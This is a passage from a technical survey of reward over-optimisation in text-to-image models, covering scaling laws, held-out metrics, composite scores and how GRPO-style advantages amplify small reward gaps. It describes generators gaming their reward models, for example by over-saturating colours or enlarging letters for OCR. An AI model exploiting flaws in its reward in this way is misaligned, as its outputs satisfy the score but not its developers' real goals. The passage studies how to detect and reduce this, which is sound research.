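| 1 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.17 | −3 |

Gao and colleagues give answer length as a similar example from language models, and think this effect, known as extremal Goodhart, is the main cause of the decline they observed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also describes strong optimisation as pushing outputs into regions where the evaluator had little training data, so superficial features dominate the score.

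Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest another cause in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score a good image can reach varies between prompts. They argue that pushing every prompt towards one global target encourages shortcuts on prompts where the target is out of reach. In their formula for the usual training loss, the target is a constant from which the reward is subtracted. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so the target can't cause the problem by itself. But their underlying concern is sound, because training continues after a prompt's images have reached the highest score that good images can get, and any further increase has to come from error in the reward.

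### Scaling laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes with optimisation strength. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which defined true quality in the experiment.

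They expressed optimisation strength as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best of n, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for n = 16, somewhat below the upper limit of log n. The gains in gold score closely followed two formulas:

best of n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how soon it starts to fall. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

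The Gaussian model explains the first term of the best-of-n formula. When n is large, m_n is close to √(2 log n) and the divergence is close to log n, so the gain in quality is nearly proportional to d. The second term, −βd², adds a decline that is missing from the Gaussian model. The target score kept rising, eventually roughly linearly with d, so a plot of the target score alone has no peak to mark where quality starts to fall.

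Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found how much. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation has nothing further to gain and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the √(log M) curve well. It grows very slowly. If it also held for images, and other things were equal, HPSv3's 1.17 million comparisons would support a gain only about 9% larger than ImageReward's 136,892.

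All these measurements come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. For images, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that excessive optimisation damages faithfulness to the prompt and image fidelity, even with reward models trained on extensive human data. Quality therefore declines in image generators too, but the constants α and β from language models shouldn't be used to choose when to stop optimising them.

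In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but this may not hold for image generators. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that a suitable penalty lets image generators reach the same high reward as training without it while maintaining image quality, though training takes longer.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue that reward hacking is unavoidable when the objective is only to maximise the average reward. The core of their proof is that, for a given prompt, a generator's average reward cannot exceed the highest reward of any single image, and can equal it only if the generator always produces images with that reward. If only one image has the highest reward, the optimal generator produces that image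 every time. The argument holds for any reward function and any training method.

It also explains why a fix tried in the DRaFT paper failed. The fix was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the reward network during training. Jena and colleagues point out that the average over all these random versions is itself a fixed reward function, so the same proof applies to it.

The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that training reaches the optimum, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the base model. It also assumes that the reward is not flat at its maximum, meaning that only one image or a few isolated ones reach the top score.

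Removing the penalty is the most important of these. With any positive β, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which still gives some probability to every image the base model can produce. The result therefore supports regularisation, as Jena and colleagues intend, but does not show that every reward-trained generator must collapse. Choosing the penalty's weight is still difficult. In their experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.4 performed best with a KL weight of 0.1 and broke down at 10, while the larger SDXL produced high-quality images at 10.

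The other assumptions matter less in practice. Real generators can't represent every distribution, but Jena and colleagues still found a severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights.

A more basic limitation is that Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as a loss of diversity. Their proof would apply even if the reward measured quality perfectly, in which case the generator would produce the single best image over and over. The output would lack variety, but the image would be excellent. The proof therefore can't establish that optimised images get worse, because that also requires the highest-scoring image to be bad. DRaFT's developers blamed reward hacking on deficiencies in the reward, while Jena and colleagues blame the objective. Both explanations can hold, since an unconstrained objective makes the images identical and a flawed reward can make them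 bad.

### Are rule-checked targets safe?

One might object that these problems affect only vague targets such as beauty. Whether a sign says ECLIPSE is a matter of fact, so a program can check it without having to predict anyone's taste. The usual reward for legible text, as *TextPecker* (2026) describes it, uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from images:

S = 1 − N_e/N_t

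Here N_t is the number of characters in the requested text, and N_e is the number of single-character changes needed to turn what the software read into that text. If the software reads ECLIPS, the score is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86.

The scoring rule is exact, but the OCR model that reads the text is a neural network and makes mistakes. *TextPecker* reports that OCR models often read malformed letters as the correct ones and skip badly distorted ones. Both errors can inflate the score, so a generator can get a high reward for lettering that a person would find defective.

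A simple rule can also have loopholes. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), a basic OCR reward led the generator to print many small copies of the same letter. A penalty based on the number of characters was meant to stop this, but someone first had to notice the problem.

Even a perfect OCR model would measure only the lettering. Wang and colleagues make the general point that checkable rewards do not measure anything the check leaves out. In *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), training on OCR alone raised text accuracy from 0.49 to 0.89. On a separate set of general prompts, average ImageReward fell from 0.575 to 0.348 and the aesthetic score fell from 5.47 to 5.40, while PickScore, UnifiedReward and an image-quality score called DeQA rose slightly. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the ImageReward drop means that the original model would win about 56% of comparisons against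 the trained model, so the drop is a mild warning.

Rule-checked rewards avoid one assumption of Jena and colleagues' proof. Every image with correct lettering gets the full score, whatever its background or layout, so no single image is best and a varied set can be optimal. But the reward does nothing to preserve that variety. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examined a Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty and tested on short prompts such as "a white sandwich". Its images all had the same pale background, and different random seeds gave nearly identical compositions. The success rate on the white sandwich prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.03, whereas the version trained with a KL penalty reached 0.84.

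Training for legibility doesn't always harm the rest of the picture. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) reports a rise in OCR accuracy from 0.93 to 0.95 together with substantially better image-quality scores. The OCR score also rose in *Flow-Map GRPO*, but ImageReward fell, so a higher OCR score alone doesn't show whether the rest of the picture got better or worse.

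## How are the scores read together to detect over-optimisation?

Gao and colleagues could see quality rise and fall because they had a gold score to plot against the target. Researchers working on image generators rarely have a gold score, so they plot several held-out metrics (ones not used to optimise the images or choose the settings) and look for the point where these stop rising with the target.

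### The procedure

1. Name the held-out metrics before the run. Suppose that optimisation has no real effect on five unrelated metrics, so each is equally likely to rise or fall. At least one will rise 97% of the time, and anyone who picks the metric afterwards can nearly always report a success. A metric that decides when training stops is no longer held out either, so the final evaluation needs others. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, for example, monitored PickScore while training generators on legible text and GenEval, and based their final evaluation on HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

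2. Fix the prompts and random seeds. Every setting gets the same prompts and the same starting noise, so that each optimised image has a partner from the base model. Some of the prompts should be new to the generator, because damage can be worse outside the training prompts.

3. Score the base model on every metric. Doing this twice with different seeds shows how much a metric moves when nothing has changed.

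4. Sweep the optimisation strength from very weak to plainly excessive. If a held-out metric is still rising at the strongest setting, the sweep has not reached its peak. The useful range has to be found again for each target. In *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), halving the KL weight from 12 to 6 made a generator collapse when the target was legible text, but gave better results when it was GenEval. The likely reason is that correcting the number or position of objects changes an image more than correcting its letters.

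5. Plot each held-out metric against the target score, with one point per setting and the base model as the starting point. Training steps make a poor horizontal axis, because some methods climb faster than others. A KL penalty slows Flow-GRPO, for example, as the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* confirms, so a comparison at equal steps would favour the penalised run simply because it had moved less.

6. Report win rates and uncertainty. With 45 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way, and with 500 prompts the margin is about 4. Extra images per prompt make the result for that prompt more precise but add no information about other prompts. For trained generators, the whole training run should also be repeated with different seeds.

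Shared starting noise saves a lot of computation. If the scores of both models' images have variance σ², and the scores of partnered images have correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

When paired scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of its value for unrelated images, so 100 pairs are as informative as 500 pairs with unrelated noise. Stronger optimisation reduces this advantage because the optimised images resemble their partners less.

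### What the patterns mean

The table assumes that the target score has risen.

| Held-out metrics | Likely meaning | Other explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rise | The images improved | The metrics share the target's errors, or none of them measures what got worse | Compare images from several seeds |
| All stay flat | The extra target score is mostly error | The target measures something the others ignore, such as spelling, or the others are insensitive | Ask people about that one quality |
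| CLIP similarity falls, preference scores hold | The images are attractive but are drifting from the prompt | The images have gained detail that the prompt doesn't mention | Ask a vision-language model about each item in the prompt |
| CLIP similarity rises, preference scores fall | The images show the prompt more literally but look worse | The developer wanted a plain style | Ask people to compare the images |
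| Quality scores hold, diversity falls | The generator is repeating a few successful images | The developer wanted a uniform look | View many seeds for one prompt |
| All fall | Over-optimisation | The developer wanted a style that these metrics score low | Score good examples of that style |

A fall in CLIP similarity alone is the hardest pattern to interpret because it can mean either extra detail or a missing subject. Given the prompt "a lighthouse", one generator might add a storm, gulls and a fishing boat, while another might produce an attractive sunset with no lighthouse. PickScore might not fall in either case, but the two can be distinguished by asking directly whether the image contains a lighthouse.

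An intended change of style can make every held-out metric fall. For example, if a developer trains a generator to produce rough two-colour prints, metrics that give polished pictures higher scores may all fall. One control is to prompt the base model for the same style and score the results. If good prints from the base model score just as low, the style explains the drop, but if they score much higher, something else has gone wrong.

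### A worked sweep

A small experiment shows how the readings change with optimisation strength. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator by then, to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. It used three KL weights and also tried DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method with no KL penalty. It then generated 64 images per prompt from each model, using the same seeds, and averaged each model's scores on the target and two held-out metrics.

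| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Implied wins over base, HPSv2 | Implied wins over base, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 | – | – |
| KL weight 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 | 51% | 64% |
| KL weight 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 | 40% | 61% |
| KL weight 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 | 13% | 24% |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 | 11% | 16% |

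The last two columns, which are not in the paper, come from multiplying each difference from the base model by 100, to restore the metrics' usual scale, and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. They are rough because the formula applies to pairs of images, not averages, but they show that a change of 0.01 in these metrics is large.

At a KL weight of 10, the aesthetic score rose by almost two points, PickScore rose and HPSv2 barely moved, which looks like a real improvement. At a weight of 1, one held-out metric, PickScore, was still above the base model, but the other, HPSv2, was below it, so a cautious developer would stop before this point or ask people to compare the images. At 0.1, both were far below the base model.

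PickScore also fell more for each point of aesthetic score gained as the weight decreased. Lowering the weight from 10 to 1 added 1.17 aesthetic points and reduced PickScore by 0.0013. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 added a similar amount, 1.08 points, but reduced PickScore by 0.0161, about twelve times as much. A bend like this in the plot is a warning of over-optimisation, even while the held-out metric is still above its starting value.

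The images confirm this interpretation of the scores. DDPO and the model with the smallest weight did not follow the prompt and produced similar pictures for every animal. The aesthetic predictor couldn't detect this because it doesn't use the prompt.

The model with a weight of 0.1 beats DDPO on all three metrics. Comparing it only with DDPO would have been misleading, because it would look like a clear success without the base model's scores.

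The best held-out results came from the largest weight in the sweep, so an even larger one might have been better. The researchers tested on the training prompts. They also reported averages without the spread between training runs, so the tiny rise in HPSv2 at weight 10 could be noise. Another developer can't simply copy the weight, because Jena and colleagues' experiments with the same generator favoured 0.1 over 10. The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the reward and on how the method calculates the divergence, which the *PRDP* code averages over 50 denoising steps.

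### A checkpoint labelled "before over-optimisation"

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 40 animal prompts and three random seeds. The target was again the aesthetic score. The held-out metrics included ImageReward and diversity, measured as the average LPIPS distance between generated images (higher is better). The paper's method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-scoring images and training the generator to reproduce them. DAS, an existing method, only searches and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Standard deviations are in brackets.

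| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DRaFT | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.46 (0.04) |
| DAS | 7.22 (0.01) | 1.07 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DAV | 8.04 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.21) | 0.53 (0.03) |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 (0.04) | 1.13 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.01) |

Lee and colleagues took DRaFT's results from what they call the last checkpoint before over-optimisation, but its ImageReward had already dropped from the base model's 0.90 to 0.19. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it would win only about 33% of comparisons with the base model. Next to their sample images, they describe the same checkpoint as the last before significant collapse, which is more accurate because images can stop improving long before they collapse.

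The standard deviation of 0.64 makes this reading less certain. DRaFT's figures could come from three runs with ImageReward scores of 0.56, 0.56 and −0.55, meaning two moderate declines and one severe one. They could also come from scores of −0.45, 0.19 and 0.83, where one run hardly declined at all. A 95% confidence interval for the average, based on three runs, is about −1.4 to 1.8, which easily includes the base model's 0.90. So ImageReward alone doesn't prove that DRaFT typically does harm here. With so few runs, it would be better to report all three results than their average.

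The loss of diversity is more certain. The same calculation gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.56, well below the base model's 0.65.

DAS reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT, 7.22, with a higher ImageReward than the base model and no loss of diversity. A method can therefore score this high without doing worse on the other metrics. DAV fits a different row of the table of patterns. Its aesthetic score was even higher and its ImageReward held up, but diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.53, a drop that scores for individual images don't show.

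### Comparing methods at the same target score

DRaFT and DAS happened to have the same target score. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) matched target scores deliberately. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, stopped each when its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, and compared the results on twelve other metrics. This makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise a weak method that has hardly changed the generator will usually have good held-out scores, while a strong one may look bad only because its developers optimised it further.

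Here are three of the seven methods and five of the twelve metrics. SGPO is Yan and colleagues' own method, and TDPO is meant to reduce over-optimisation.

| Model | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | CLIP similarity | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.601 |
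| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 0.232 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.653 |

All five held-out metrics fell under DDPO, though the aesthetic score had risen by only half a point. Under TDPO, PickScore was almost unchanged but the other four fell, ImageReward by a large amount, so one held-out metric is not enough to detect over-optimisation. SGPO had the best result of the three, with four metrics rising and HPSv2 falling by 0.002.

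The match isn't exact, however. TDPO gained 0.558 points of aesthetic score and SGPO gained 0.453, so TDPO's gain was 23% larger. Interpolating between saved checkpoints on either side of 6.0 would fix this.

Some of the metrics are also not fully held out for SGPO. During the middle denoising steps, its training reward includes a term that depends on changes in CLIP similarity, which gives it an advantage on that metric. During the last steps, the reward favours closeness to the base model's output. This may help SGPO on FID, another of the twelve metrics, which measures how much two sets of images differ. The base model's FID entry is blank, which suggests that its images were the reference set. PickScore and ImageReward are better evidence for SGPO because its reward includes neither.

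Comparing methods at a matched score of 6.0 also can't show what happens at 7 or 8. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison at several levels and found that SGPO held up well while the aesthetic score was below 7, but declined slightly late in training. It stayed ahead of the other methods throughout.

### Composite scores and what they hide

Several plots are harder to take in than one, so some researchers combine the held-out metrics into a composite. Wang, Liang and colleagues call theirs a gold score, though unlike Gao and colleagues' gold score it doesn't define true quality. It divides each metric by the base model's value and averages the three results:

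gold score = ⅓ · (HPSv2/HPSv2_base + ImageReward/ImageReward_base + UnifiedReward/UnifiedReward_base)

GRPO-Guard found that a rule in Flow-GRPO, meant to limit the size of each update, never limited updates towards images with above-average rewards. Its method repairs this rule. The paper trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three targets, with and without the repair. Scores are defined so that the base model scores 1.

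| Target and method | Target score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Legible text, Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| Legible text, GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 3.29 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| GenEval, GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 3.22 | 0.89 |
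| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |
| PickScore, GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 0.337 | 1.47 | 3.54 | 1.20 |

The gold score works well for legible text and GenEval. Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard reached nearly the same target score, so the comparison is fair, and Flow-GRPO had the lower gold score. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each of these targets also preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality. But GRPO-Guard's gold score on GenEval was still 0.89, so it reduced the damage from over-optimisation without removing it.

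The PickScore runs are more worrying. Flow-GRPO's gold score rose to 1.16, and all three of its components rose too. But Wang, Liang and colleagues report that the generator drew nearly identical faces from different seeds and distorted people's bodies. Each component scores one image at a time, so none of them can measure whether faces repeat across images. The components also rose despite the distorted bodies, which were visible in individual images.

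Dividing by the base model's value also makes the result depend on ImageReward's arbitrary zero point. ImageReward's rise from 1.06 to 1.40 counts as a 32% improvement and accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the gold score. Adding 2 to every ImageReward score would shrink the rise to 11% and the gold score to 1.09. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose average ImageReward was 0.015 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a rise to 0.5 would count as a 33-fold improvement. Dividing each change by the base model's standard deviation avoids this problem.

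Wang, Chen and colleagues built a different kind of composite for *GDRO*, a training method that learns from a fixed collection of scored images. They average UnifiedReward's scores for faithfulness to the prompt, coherence and style, each between 1 and 5, and multiply the result by the target score r:

corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2

Here û is the average UnifiedReward score. They subtract 3 because û usually lies between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw. They trained FLUX.1 on legible text. They then showed 21 people 20 sets of four images, with one image from each model below, and asked them to pick the best image in each set.

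| Model | Legible text score | Average UnifiedReward | Corrected score | Votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 3.419 | 0.570 | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 | 8.1% |

(The remaining votes were ties, and the printed UnifiedReward scores give GDRO a corrected score of 0.565, not 0.570.)

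The corrected score fell between steps 160 and 400 while the target kept rising, so it detected Flow-GRPO's over-optimisation. But at step 400 the corrected score was still higher than FLUX.1's, even though people chose FLUX.1 four times as often for quality. The two Flow-GRPO models may have split votes because their images were similar, but together they still received only 26% of the votes.

The error comes from including the target in the composite. Between FLUX.1 and step 400, the target rose by 63% and û − 3 fell by 31%, so their product rose by 13%. The ranking also depends on the constant, since subtracting 3.2 instead of 3 would put step 400 below FLUX.1. The composite therefore can't be used to determine whether the images improved.

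The last gains in target score brought little improvement in spelling that people could see. When people judged which image had the most accurate text, 83% of the votes were ties between the three trained models, although two had a target score of 0.87 and the third had 0.95. Flow-GRPO had made the letters larger and straighter, which made them easier for the text-recognition software to read but left less room for other details. In one example from GDRO, correct but slanted lettering scored only 0.50.

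UnifiedReward fell by 0.13 points between FLUX.1 and step 400, which would look flat on a chart of its full 1-to-5 scale. Changes in a held-out metric should therefore be compared with its normal variation, as measured by the repeated scoring of the base model.

For GenEval, Wang, Chen and colleagues left faithfulness to the prompt out of the average because it rose as the images got worse. They sensibly explain that GenEval's prompts list objects and their attributes, so an image can lose its background detail and still match the prompt perfectly. But they made the change after seeing the results, and it affects the conclusion. Without faithfulness, the most heavily optimised model has a corrected score of 0.464, about the same as FLUX.1's 0.465. When it is included, the printed scores give 0.509 against 0.438, so the model appears to have improved. This is a good reason to choose the components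 in advance and publish each one beside the composite.

### Averages over different prompts

An average over prompts can hide damage in the same way as an average over metrics, because the highest score a good image can reach differs between prompts. In this invented example, 80% of the prompts ask for detailed scenes and 20% ask for simple line drawings:

| Prompts | Highest target score of a good image | Target score before | Target score after | Change in held-out metric |
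|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scenes (80%) | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 | +0.4 |
| Line drawings (20%) | 6 | 5.0 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | – | 5.4 | 7.5 | +0.12 |

No good line drawing can score 7.5 on this target, so the generator must have started adding colour and shading, or something worse, and one prompt in five now gets a bad image. The averages alone don't reveal this problem because both rise.

A single threshold can't separate good scores from bad ones. In one of Ba and colleagues' training runs, human experts found that reward hacking on a particular prompt began at step 200. At step 300, the prompt's average CLIP similarity was 0.22, which doesn't look alarming next to another prompt's 0.14 at the same step. The change in the prompt's own score is more informative, since it fell from 0.29 at step 100 to 0.16 by step 500.

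Win rates help because every prompt counts equally. Ba and colleagues also report the share of images that beat the base model's on every metric (the joint domination rate) and the share that lose on every metric (the joint collapse rate). Their four metrics were HPSv2, CLIP similarity, the image-only scorer HP, and ICT, their own measure of how well an image matches its text. A generator trained on HPSv2 alone beat the base model on HPSv2 for 88% of images, but its win rates on the other three metrics were 37%, 42% and 50%. It won on all four for only 8.0% of images and lost on all four for 3.1%.

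If the four outcomes were unrelated, multiplying the win rates would predict a joint domination rate of about 6.8%, so the observed 8.0% is only slightly above chance. Ba and colleagues' own method reached 17.1%, against a prediction of about 13%. The joint rate also falls automatically as metrics are added, and a trivial loss on one metric counts as much as a severe one. The four metrics include the ones that Ba and colleagues trained on, so their rate isn't a held-out result.

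The average and the win rate can also favour different models. The generator trained on HPSv2 had a higher average CLIP similarity than the base model, 0.350 against 0.337, but won on only 37% of images. A few large gains could explain this. However, every fine-tuned model in the paper has an average of about 0.35, including those with win rates well below 50%, so the base model's average may be a misprint. Plotting the change for every prompt would show which explanation is right.

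Such a plot also shows which images to inspect. Images from the prompts with the largest rises in target score and the largest falls in held-out metrics are the most likely to reveal a shortcut. A vision-language model can do some of this inspection. In a test by Ba and colleagues, GPT-4o was given examples of typical failures in images optimised for each reward model, and it agreed with human experts about whether an image showed reward hacking in 90.5% of 200 cases.

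## What happens to the other scores when a model is trained on one?

The aesthetic predictor that *PRDP* and DAV optimised does not use the prompt, so training on it could make a generator stop depicting the subject of the prompt. Other researchers have trained generators on preference models, object detectors and vision-language judges, which do use the prompt. Even with these rewards, some of the other scores fall, and which ones depends on the reward.

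### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro in four reinforcement learning runs, each with a different reward. Janus-Pro builds a picture as a sequence of discrete pieces, much as a language model builds a sentence, so the results may not apply exactly to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise.

The rewards were HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPSv2 and the detector. Hong and colleagues tracked eight metrics over about 3,000 training steps: the three individual rewards plus the aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA, VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

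Training on the detector or the prompt-match judge steadily raised the reward in use but clearly lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and prompt-match scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. In a larger version of Janus-Pro, training on the detector also raised the prompt-match score, because both depend on recognising the requested objects.

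The HPSv2 run also broke down, with its metrics starting to collapse shortly after step 1,200, where the published curves stop. The detector and prompt-match scores had already dropped by then, so anyone watching them could have stopped the run before the collapse.

The generated images are consistent with the score curves. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, while training on the detector or the prompt-match judge produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. A large object on a plain background is presumably easy to detect. All four runs also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

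Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave smaller but steadier gains. Over-saturation and malformed objects persisted because the optimiser could still raise the combined score by using strong colour, which HPSv2 scores highly.

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For a prompt about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives the grades for the versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion weights.

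| Trained on | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt-match judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
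| HPSv2 and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Every reward improved every grade of the smaller model. This is hard to reconcile with the training curves, where aesthetic quality fell on three metrics during the detector run. The prompts and the judge were different, and the smaller model's grades started so low that almost any sensible reward may have helped it.

Training on HPSv2 raised the larger model's aesthetic grade by 0.10 but lowered its realism by 0.07 and its consistency by 0.02. The benchmark's overall score, which gives consistency a weight of 70%, fell from 0.469 to 0.451. An unweighted average of the three grades would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515, and would not have shown the losses in realism and consistency.

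Combining HPSv2 and the detector worked better here than the training curves suggest. It raised all three of the larger model's grades, and each was higher than with either reward alone.

### When the preference scores rise together

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in FLUX.1-dev, a flow model. They trained it with Flow-GRPO on several rewards. Under HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. Under UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

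They then scored the trained models on four measures of image quality and three benchmarks of faithfulness to the prompt. One benchmark, their own UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check one to five requirements for each of 600 prompts. Another, T2I-CompBench, tests attributes, object counts and spatial relations. The last row of the table is the paper's own method.

| Trained on | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
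|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Pairwise preferences | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

In the HPSv2 row, all four quality scores rose and all three benchmarks fell. A developer who checked only PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score would have reported an improvement on three held-out metrics.

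On UniGenBench, the score for following the requested style fell the most, from 83.9 to 75.2, as one would expect if HPSv2 pushed every picture towards the same saturated look. GenEval's counting score fell from 71.6 to 62.8. On T2I-CompBench, the scores for colour, shape and texture rose, but those for number and spatial position fell.

The UnifiedReward row is more troubling because every score in it rose, including the three benchmarks. The images did follow their prompts better, but they also drifted towards the dark style, and no metric in the table detected this drift. Likewise, all seven scores rose in the run that combined HPSv2 and CLIP, although some of the over-saturation remained. The table has only one checkpoint for each run, so it can't show whether any of these metrics fell later.

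### How small score gaps become large updates

Wang, Li and colleagues trace the problem to the way Flow-GRPO uses its rewards. Within each prompt's group of images, eight in this study, it converts each reward r into an advantage A, which sets how hard training pushes towards or away from that image:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 get the same advantages. Training therefore pushes just as hard towards the best image in the second group, even though that image may score highest only because of a quirk in the reward model.

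The paper calls this an illusory advantage and shows that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and the HPSv2 run went wrong sooner, as this explanation predicts. The effect could also reinforce itself, because images generated from the same prompt become more alike as a generator loses variety.

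The paper's method replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates reduce the amplification because they are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

That can't be the full explanation, because the method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are.

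Win rates limit the effect of an extreme score. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven equal ones, its advantage under the ordinary formula is 2.65. With win rates from a consistent ranking, no image's advantage can exceed 1.53. The size of the lead also stops mattering, so once an image beats the rest of its group, exaggerating the feature that the reward model overrates doesn't increase its advantage. A model that sees both images may also be better at choosing between similar ones.

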